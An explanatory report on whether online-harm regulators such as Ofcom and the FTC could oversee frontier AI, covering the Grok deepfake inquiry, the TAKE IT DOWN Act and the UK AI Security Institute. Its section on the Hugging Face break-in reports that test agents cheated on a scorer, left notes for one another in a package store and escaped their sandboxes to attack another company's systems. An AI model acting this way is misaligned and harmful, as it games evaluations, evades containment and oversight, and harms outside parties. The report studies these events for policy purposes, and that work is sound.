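# Online-harm regulators as possible overseers of frontier AI

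## What content-harm regulators do and what frontier oversight requires

Content-harm regulators are public agencies with a legal duty, called a content-harm mandate, to reduce particular kinds of harmful material or contact online. The best-known kinds are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate pictures or video, real or AI-generated, published without the depicted person's consent. Legislators wrote most of these mandates with social networks and pornography sites in mind. After chatbots and image generators became able to produce the same material, the agencies began sending questions about AI products too.

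Governments are looking for someone to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier oversight means checking how companies train, test, internally use and release these models, and restricting those activities where needed. Content-harm regulators already exist, employ investigators and deal with some of these companies. How much these advantages help depends on how similar the two jobs are.

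### Four agencies and their daily work

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. Since May 2026 it has also enforced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) within 48 hours of a valid request.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, oversees broadcasting, phones, post and radio spectrum, and the Online Safety Act 2023 added the safety of online services to its remit. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

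Australia's eSafety Commissioner began in 2015 as an office for children's online safety and now covers adults too. It takes complaints, orders services to remove material, and registers co-regulatory codes. Industry drafts or helps draft such codes, and a public regulator approves them and can enforce them or take them into account.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms and search engines. Its AI Office also supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so the Commission is the only one of the four that does both jobs.

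Content-harm regulation starts with services that the public can already use. A statute defines which of them the regulator oversees, and these are called regulated services. Under the British statute, their operators must assess the risk of illegal material, give users a way to complain, take illegal material down quickly once they know of it and, where pornography is present, check users' ages. Ofcom, the British regulator, describes its job as judging whether sites and apps "have taken appropriate steps" to protect people in the UK, so it assesses a company's systems more than any single post. Companies employ trust and safety professionals to find, judge and limit harmful content and conduct, and regulators also hire from this profession.

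Some content-harm rules already apply to AI products without changes. For example, Ofcom has opened a case on Novi, a companion chatbot, over ordinary age-check duties, as GRC Report described in *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

### How a deepfake chatbot comes before Ofcom

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, after widespread reports that people were using the Grok chatbot there to make non-consensual intimate images and sexualised images of children. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the AI company xAI built Grok as a general-purpose assistant and that X embedded a version of it in its own service. Because X is a regulated service, its operator must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering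 intimate-image abuse and child sexual abuse material, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An image-making chatbot inside the service adds to the risk that the operator has to assess, so Ofcom can ask what the operator knew about the chatbot and what it did in response.

Ofcom can make the company answer using a compulsory information power, which is a legal power to demand documents, data or answers, with a penalty for refusal. In an update on the case, Ofcom warned that firms can expect fines if they fail to respond accurately, completely and on time. Its researchers also planned to try the product in February and March with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the operator £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue,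 whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off the service.

But going through the platform also limits the inquiry. By February Ofcom had conceded that its investigation did not include xAI, the company that trained the model, and that the Act restricted what it could do about illegal images from standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Parliament has since narrowed the gap somewhat with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which a minister said lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under illegal-content duties (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Those duties would still concern what a product shows its users.

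### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Agents are models that run programs and take actions on their own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. The test was also partly broken. For 198 of its 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

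On 8 July the agents began leaving notes for one another in the internal store where they fetched software packages, and they reached the internet through flaws in the same store. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents using the store as a message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want clues about how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

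Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

In the OpenAI incident, unlike the Grok case, no member of the public typed a request and nobody posted an illegal image. OpenAI reports no effect on its customer data or products. A content-harm regulator would have received no user complaint and had no post to take down. Of the parties involved, Hugging Face most resembled a regulated service, since its users upload and share files, but it was the victim. The important decisions were a few that OpenAI made internally between May and July about how to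 isolate agents, whom to tell about an alert, and when to halt a run.

Afterwards, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises for an inquiry. OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it flagged. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgement calls in the drafting. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour. Still, an investigator with the power to compel information would not depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

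### The tasks of frontier oversight

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Filling several of them would require an overseer that does not yet exist. Those gaps and the Hugging Face case together point to six tasks for that overseer. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in Ofcom's work under its content-harm mandate.

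| Task | What the overseer does | Nearest content-harm equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Runs structured tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks | Hands-on audit of a chatbot already in public use |
| Security | Checks that intruders cannot steal a model or take over the systems around it | None to speak of |
| Containment | Checks the limits on what a model can reach during training, testing and internal use | None to speak of |
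| Safety-case review | Judges a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Review of a platform's risk assessment |
| Incident investigation | Works out what a model did, why, and which warnings staff missed | Compliance investigation with compelled documents |
| Power to stop | Halts a training run, an internal use or a release | Court order that cuts off a live service |

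The comparison in the right-hand column is generous. A platform's risk assessment covers offences that criminal law already defines and users already report. A safety case for a frontier model may have to cover behaviour that no model has yet shown, and its reviewer has no settled methods to rely on. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In it, AISI warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and said it saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. A court order to block a website also would not have stopped OpenAI's test run on 27 June.

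AISI is the British body that comes closest to doing this work. It is a government institute that tests frontier models and has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. A minister told Parliament, in another exchange on Westminster Brief, that AISI tested Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their launch. AISI gets this pre-deployment access (an outside evaluator's access to a model before release) only because companies agree to it. It has no enforcement powers. It also stays out of Ofcom's remit, since a 2025 government letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

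Britain's AISI has frontier expertise but no legal powers, and the country's online-harms regulator can enforce the law but does not have much frontier expertise. The select committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, rather than a merger of the two. The new body would have power to pause high-risk training and testing and to delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

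### The transfer question

Transfer means using what an agency has built under a content-harm mandate for frontier oversight. Three assets might transfer:

- staff, who know how to investigate technology companies and how people misuse their products;
- powers, above all the power to compel information;
- relationships with industry, from working contacts to jointly drafted codes.

A legislature could use Ofcom's legal powers as a model without using its staff, or the reverse. It could copy Ofcom's information powers into a statute for a new AI regulator that hires nobody from Ofcom, or it could second Ofcom's investigators to a body with different powers. Whether Ofcom should regulate frontier AI is therefore at least two questions, one about whether its powers suit the task and one about whether its staff do.

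Even a useful asset does little good unless the agency is also independent and accepted as legitimate. It has to be independent of politicians who might want a favoured company left alone, and of the industry. Otherwise it risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates at the public's expense. To be legitimate, it needs the public, the courts and the companies to accept it as a proper judge of frontier models, which is harder if many of them already regard it as a censor.

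The case for giving this work to content-harm regulators is that agencies learn by doing. Ofcom's staff have had to find out how a chatbot fits into a platform, what to ask its operator and how to test it by hand, and a new agency would start without that experience. Narayan made a related point about Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Rules need an institution to enforce them, and content-harm regulators already exist, although the 1833 inspectorate was a new body. The British government has leaned towards having existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, as a minister put it in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). But she described the most advanced systems as posing "distinct opportunities and risks", so her answer does not settle who should oversee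 them. So far there is more evidence of regulators' activity than of their learning. An audit of Grok shows that Ofcom set out to test a public chatbot, but not that its staff could assess an unreleased model's ability to break into computers.

One argument against giving frontier oversight to online-harm regulators is that the two jobs are plainly different. Ofcom and two other regulators told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that their AI powers apply to use and deployment, and that they cannot refuse or pre-approve a new AI product, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee's report in September, summarised in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, confirmed that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them. A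 legislature can grant these powers by passing a law, so their absence alone shows only what Ofcom can do today.

Crowding out is harder to prevent through legislation. Content-harm duties involve a steady stream of identifiable victims and often deadlines, while frontier oversight consists largely of watching for rare events that happen out of public sight. An agency head with one spare team and a queue of people asking for intimate images of themselves to be removed will probably assign the team to those requests, and that choice would be hard to fault. The February hearing offers some support for this concern, since witnesses complained of thin resources and largely reactive enforcement. But the starkest figure, a budget frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, was for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, so it is weak evidence about Ofcom. A separate budget and team might protect frontier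 work from competing demands, but the more separate they become, the less the frontier team gains from sitting inside a content-harm regulator.

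## The Federal Trade Commission and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes the FTC responsible for enforcing the removal of nonconsensual intimate images, which is a small part of the agency's work. Another part of the Act makes it a crime to publish such images or threaten to, and the Justice Department prosecutes those cases. The details of Section 3 affect how well the FTC's experience would transfer to overseeing frontier AI, because they determine what its staff examine and therefore what they learn.

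### From a removal request to a fine

Section 3 applies to "covered platforms". The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions*, defines these as websites, online services and apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, videos, images or games, or publish, host or make available NCII in the regular course of business. Broadband providers and email are exempt. A site that consists mainly of material its owner selected, with some incidental chat, such as a newspaper with a comments page, is also exempt unless it regularly publishes, hosts or makes available NCII.

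A chatbot that answers one user at a time fits this definition poorly, because a private conversation with a machine is hard to call a forum. X clearly is a forum, so a person whose face appears in a Grok deepfake posted there can demand its removal. But Section 3 places no duty on a company merely for training the model that made the image. The platform must remove an image only after someone has published it and the person shown has asked for its removal.

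The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, must make the request in writing. A valid request contains a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, though this duty may not cover cropped or recoloured versions. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, which is one source of the free-speech criticism of the Act.

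If the picture is still up after 48 hours, the person can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The site also accepts complaints about platforms that have no request process. Section 3 sets no deadline for the FTC to act on a complaint, so someone who wants a particular image removed may still have to wait.

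The statute treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. A company can therefore owe civil penalties for a first offence, which is generally not the case for an ordinary unfair or deceptive practice. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

If a platform missed 1,000 valid requests and each counted as a single violation, the most it could owe would be 1,000 × $53,088, or $53,088,000. A real penalty would probably be much smaller, because the FTC Act requires courts to consider the company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the effect on its business. A platform that handled 99,000 requests on time and missed 1,000 because of a software fault could also rely on the word "reasonably" to argue that it had complied.

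The maximum penalty depends on how violations are counted. In *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, the law firm Reed Smith raises the possibility that the FTC might count a separate violation each time a platform shows an image to a viewer (an impression). If each of those 1,000 images had 100 impressions, there would be 100,000 violations and a maximum penalty of about $5.3 billion. The FTC has not yet tested either method in a public case under the Act.

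### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, X and the dating companies Match Group and Bumble. He asked for more than the statute requires. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, he told platforms to give every request an identifying number, so that the victim, the company and the FTC would know they were discussing the same image. He also asked them to consider technology that stops removed images from reappearing, and to share the resulting data with two organisations that help victims.

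The FTC (2026) began enforcing Section 3 on 19 May and opened its complaint site the same day. A day later it wrote to a dozen "nudify" websites, which offer tools that turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. It said the sites appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images.

The warning letter, which the FTC (2026) also published as a template, was a modest first step. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote that staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to comply, but that this was not a formal finding of a violation. He asked each site to contact the agency within 48 hours to discuss its plan for complying, and said staff were monitoring the market. He objected to the missing request process, but did not address how the tools work, which models they run on, or whether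 anyone should offer them.

As of December 2026, the FTC appears not to have sued anyone under Section 3. The closest case concerned sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. In October the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to sextortion victims, and a federal court temporarily halted the firm's activities. The FTC alleges that the firm and its affiliates misled victims into paying at least $60 million. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (October 12-16, 2026)* lists the legal bases for the case as the FTC Act and rules on telemarketing, reviews and financial information. The list doesn't include the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the FTC could have brought this case without it.

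When enforcement against platforms began, the Justice Department had already announced a first conviction and a second prosecution under the Act's criminal provisions and had obtained a warrant to seize two domains that published forged intimate images, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*.

The FTC has gone half a year without a public case, so there is very little on record about what its staff have learned from enforcing the Act. That is a problem for anyone who wants to build on that experience. The FTC may still have been active, since its investigations are normally confidential, and platforms may have complied because of the letters.

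### How much AI knowledge the work needs

Enforcing Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires very little knowledge of AI. An investigator has to find out when a request arrived, whether it was valid, when the platform removed the image and what it did about copies. The investigator can get most of this from a request log with timestamps.

Platforms commonly find copies of a removed picture by hashing. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from each image file, and identical files produce the same hash. A platform can therefore keep the hash of a picture it has removed, without keeping the picture itself, and compare it with the hash of every new upload. Some methods also catch slightly altered copies. An investigator who checks such a system needs to understand databases and error rates, but not how an image model produces a picture.

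The Act covers both real images and realistic fakes, so FTC staff rarely need to establish whether a picture came from a camera or a model, the one question that might have required such knowledge. This is sensible for victims, who should not have to prove how someone made an image of them. It also means that the agency could handle thousands of deepfake complaints without its staff learning much about deepfakes.

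Some of the experience could still be useful. The Hugging Face inquiry was partly about when OpenAI's staff saw a warning and what they did next. An investigator who has dealt with platforms that deny receiving requests would know to ask for the alert, the name of the person who read it and the reply. But the investigator would need help with the rest of the case, such as judging whether a sandbox was badly designed or whether an agent's written reasoning explained its actions.

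The FTC's industry contacts from this work are also incomplete. Ferguson's letter went to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop large AI models, and X, which hosts Grok. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Because the letters concerned removal requests, the contacts at these companies are also likely to be lawyers and trust and safety staff rather than the people who run training clusters.

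### Staff and money

Since February 2023 the FTC has had an Office of Technology, set up to bring engineers and other technical experts into its investigations. But the agency as a whole was shrinking before it began enforcing the Act. Ferguson told a House appropriations panel in May 2025 that the workforce had fallen from about 1,300 at the start of the fiscal year to about 1,200, and that he was aiming for about 1,100. The FTC's annual budget was then about $426 million, and it requested about $384 million for fiscal 2026.

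The full-agency totals overstate what is available for AI because they include competition lawyers, economists and the people who handle fraud complaints. Section 3 of the Act gives the FTC a new duty but provides no money for it. When the agency announced the start of enforcement, it gave no headcount or budget for the work and did not mention the Office of Technology.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the cost of another online-safety bill, the Kids Off Social Media Act, at $4 million over five years, according to NetChoice's *KOSMA's "Low Cost" Is a High Price for Speech*. NetChoice, an industry group that opposes the bill, complains that the estimate makes it look cheap. The estimate works out to $800,000 a year, or the cost of a few experienced employees. The bill deals with children's accounts and would involve different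 work, so the figure gives a rough sense of scale but is not an estimate for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Still, if Congress expects online-safety enforcement to cost about this much, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's mandate is unlikely to pay for a laboratory that can test frontier models.

Other consumer problems compete for the same FTC staff. On 28 October the FTC ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to explain whether they use personal data to set different prices for different customers (Arnold & Porter, *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries*, 2026). The companies must document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. FTC staff probably learn more about automated systems from this work than from enforcing image removal, though a pricing algorithm is very different from an agent that writes and runs its own code.

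### Chatbots and false claims about AI

The FTC was already examining AI products before May 2026. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and handle what users tell the chatbots. The orders were part of a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without first accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

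This study is closer to frontier oversight than anything in Section 3. By asking about testing before release, the FTC can obtain documents on how a developer measures a model's behaviour, what result it considers acceptable and who can delay a launch. OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI were also developing some of the most capable models at the time. But the study concerned products that talk to children, and the FTC relied on the companies to describe their own tests. Reading those descriptions is easier than designing a test, and much easier than noticing that a test has missed something.

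In its deception cases the agency has had to go a little further and ask whether a claim about AI was true. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human one. In 2025 it accused Workado of claiming that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. These cases raise real, if basic, evaluation questions about what the company measured, on what data, and whether the result matches the advertised number. An earlier case, brought against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, did not depend on a false claim. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

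Each of these companies had already sold or used its system, so the FTC could check something specific, such as an advertised accuracy claim or the treatment of an innocent shopper. An unreleased model has no customers to complain about it, and its most worrying abilities may be ones the developer has never advertised.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then reported incidents in which their agents left test environments and carried out cyberattacks. A 2024 FTC inquiry also involved the two developers, but it concerned their partnerships with cloud providers and the effect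 on competition (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

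*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or only wants its evidence. The latter would make more sense, because METR's staff have already read the agents' messages and reasoning and could explain the developers' documents to FTC lawyers. The FTC's ordinary authority is also mostly limited to for-profit businesses. Congress removed that limit for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but only for enforcing Section 3, so the change does not help the FTC in an AI case.

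A senior official told ABC News that the FTC was looking into unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Deception and unfairness are separate legal theories and would lead to different cases.

A deception case needs a claim or omission that would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, which is why the FTC asked for marketing materials along with incident records. Suppose a developer had told business customers that it keeps experimental agents isolated, while its own security staff knew that agents were reaching the internet. Without running a model, the FTC could compare the two sets of documents, much as it compared Workado's advertised accuracy with the test result. But a developer can avoid this kind of case by promising less.

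The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if a company made no promise. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has sued companies over weak data security. Poor containment of an AI agent looks similar, because in both cases a company fails to take reasonable precautions and outsiders are harmed. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

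The FTC would have difficulty showing consumer injury in the Hugging Face case, because the direct victim was another company, not OpenAI's customers. It could argue that people who rely on Hugging Face's files faced a likely injury, or that the next escaped agent may take personal data. Those arguments might succeed, but they would only indirectly address what made the incident alarming, which was that a developer lost control of its own agents during a test.

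The Act's fines would not carry over either. Mufarrige's letter to the nudify sites mentions court injunctions for unfair or deceptive acts in general, and civil penalties "in addition" for covered platforms that violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act. For a first offence outside such a rule, the FTC's main tool is an order on future conduct. Such an order could still matter a great deal. In data-security settlements, the FTC has often required a company to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it for up to 20 years. A similar order would place an AI developer under a kind of continuing oversight. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi.

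Ferguson leads the agency and co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new body on AI. Mufarrige's bureau normally handles consumer-protection cases and wrote to the nudify sites, so he may well be overseeing both that work and the investigation. Curi's two reports do not name the bureau or the investigators, or describe anyone moving over from work on intimate images.

The timing makes it unlikely that the Act gave the FTC much of its expertise for the AI investigation. Enforcement of Section 3 began on 19 May, and the investigation opened that summer, so staff had weeks, or at most a few months, to learn from removal complaints. The FTC was able to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because it is a consumer-protection agency with a very wide remit. Its general power over unfair and deceptive practices is decades older than the Act, and it could have opened the investigation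 without it.

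## Ofcom and the UK AI Security Institute

Ofcom's online-safety powers cover only services that fit the definitions in the Online Safety Act 2023, so they are narrower than the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Ministers introduced the bill eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a user-to-user service, where people can encounter what other users post or generate. The Grok account on X qualifies, and so would a companion app whose users build characters for one another to talk to. The Act also covers chatbots that work as search engines, which include any service that lets people search more than one website or database. An assistant that searches the live web before answering probably counts. A company whose chatbot produces pornography must check that its users are adults,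 the duty at issue in Ofcom's case on Novi.

The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search several sites or generate pornography. If such a chatbot gave a teenager advice on self-harm, its operator would not breach any duty under the Act.

These boundaries have little to do with the model. Someone could ask Grok for an illegal image on X, where the Act applied, then make the same request in the separate Grok app, outside Ofcom's remit. The distinction makes some sense for deepfakes, since much of the damage comes when other people see the picture. It makes very little sense for a model that can break into computers, which is just as dangerous whether or not its users can see one another's posts.

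In February 2026, with the Grok scandal still in the news, the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's illegal-content duties. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that the House of Lords backed two different responses in March. One, proposed by Beeban Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. The offence would also cover suppliers that had not assessed their chatbots for these harms or had not reduced the risks they found. Peers passed her amendment by 203 votes to 148, although the government objected that it would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge.

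They also backed the government's own amendment, which lets the technology secretary change the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, said the government had deliberately drawn the power broadly because no stable technological line separates one kind of chatbot from another. Ministers would consult, then bring regulations to both Houses for approval. Kidron complained that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

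The power is now law, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and her complaint has held up so far. In its October update on the Grok case, Ofcom was still planning to "engage with" the chatbot's developer about how the Online Safety Act applies to the separate app. Ofcom would probably have mentioned any new duties it had to enforce. So by December ministers had the power to close the gap by regulation, but they do not appear to have used it.

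Kidron's version would have been more interesting for frontier oversight. She cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks such as a school shooting. These tests were rough capability evaluations, and anyone enforcing a duty to assess chatbots for such harms would have to learn to run better ones. Terrorism advice is also one of the few subjects where a content-harm regulator and a frontier overseer would worry about the same chatbot answers. The government's power is wide enough to lead to similar rules, but ministers' promise concerned illegal content, and they could keep it by imposing duties much like those platforms already have.

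### The investigation of X

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. By October it had used its formal powers to collect what it calls an extensive amount of information, and was deciding whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must send X a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision. After nine months, it had not reached the provisional view. Some of the delay comes from the need to be fair to X, and the case is large. But AI agents can do harm much faster than this, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where they did their damage in about three days.

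Ofcom says it examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X made moderation decisions after a report. Someone investigating Grok itself would have asked what pictures xAI trained it on, why it generated images undressing real people, and what tests the company ran before release, but Ofcom lists no such questions. Its staff may have learned some of the answers, because X's risk assessment should have covered Grok, but they did not need to understand the model's training or measure what else it could do.

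Ofcom's staff did find at least one fault that seems to have been separate from the deepfakes. While gathering evidence, they discovered that in some circumstances accounts with no proof of age could still open pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X changed its service, and Ofcom dropped age checks from the rest of the investigation but continued to monitor them. Finding a control that fails for some accounts is useful work. An overseer checking the limits on an AI agent would also have to look for gaps in them, but the agent would be looking for those gaps too.

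The separate Grok app is the best evidence for the value of Ofcom's industry relationships, because Ofcom obtained changes to it without an illegal-content duty to enforce. Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made in the app, but it held talks with xAI (now SpaceXAI), and the company blocked the app from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. The company later stopped people with UK internet addresses from using the app's image generator for pornography, and stopped its companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users.

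It is hard to know how much the relationship contributed to the changes. X and SpaceXAI share an owner, who was facing a possible fine of 10% of worldwide revenue in a related case, and ministers were promising legislation. Pornography on the app may also have come under the age-check duties. A frontier developer with no open case against it would have less reason to cooperate. The changes also disrupted SpaceXAI's business fairly little, since a block based on a UK internet address leaves the product unchanged everywhere else (and a virtual private network will often get round it). Delaying a model worldwide would be more disruptive for a developer.

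Ofcom has also negotiated with X over terrorist and hate content. In May X promised that when people flag suspected illegal posts through its UK reporting tool, it will review them within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X is sending Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The first report showed X meeting both targets, but Ofcom remains worried about how effectively the company removes illegal material.

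Both findings can be true because the targets measure speed. If users send 1,000 reports, X can take longer than 48 hours to review 150 of them and still meet the 85% target. It can also review the other 850 on time but reach the wrong decisions. Ofcom says it will check X's figures against its own tests. An overseer of frontier models would need to do the same, since a developer could also meet a testing target with a poor test.

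On 6 October Ofcom opened a case that comes closer to oversight before release. It is investigating whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of a new feature, Instagram Instants, before launching it. The Online Safety Act requires a provider to assess a significant change to its service before making it. If Ofcom enforces that duty firmly, companies will get used to a regulator asking what they knew when they launched. But Meta did not need Ofcom's permission to launch, and Ofcom opened its investigation after the launch.

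Ofcom's staff have experience with this kind of document. They reviewed 104 risk assessments from online services in 2025. Several hundred people at Ofcom work on online safety, with a budget of tens of millions of pounds a year, and the Act allows Ofcom to recover the cost through fees on large providers. Ofcom has fewer AI specialists. In 2025 it counted about 60 among more than 100 technology staff, and their work also covers phone networks, broadcasting and radio spectrum. Sixty is a respectable number for a regulator, but the Grok case did not require them to evaluate a frontier model, so it provides little evidence of whether they could.

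### What AISI has and how it gets access

AISI, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, evaluates frontier models. By November 2025 it had tested more than 30, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Its researchers study, among other things, whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether their safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, and whether people could lose control of them. AISI has put its budget at about £66 million a year. It can spend much of that on technical work because it has no complaints to answer or fines to defend in court.

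AISI belonged to the science department, which the government abolished in 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the science department's cyber bill. AISI now seems to work close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office led the October announcement of new defences against AI risks and published it jointly with AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre.

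The politics have also moved in AISI's favour. Narayan, the AI minister, now sits in the Cabinet. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs he had needed persuading to put an AI minister there and was "extremely relieved" that he had. At the same hearing he read out parts of AISI's letter on the pace of AI development. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* and similar bulletins tend to report Ofcom's work among routine regulatory news, while AISI's warnings go directly to the Prime Minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he has set up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, and that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

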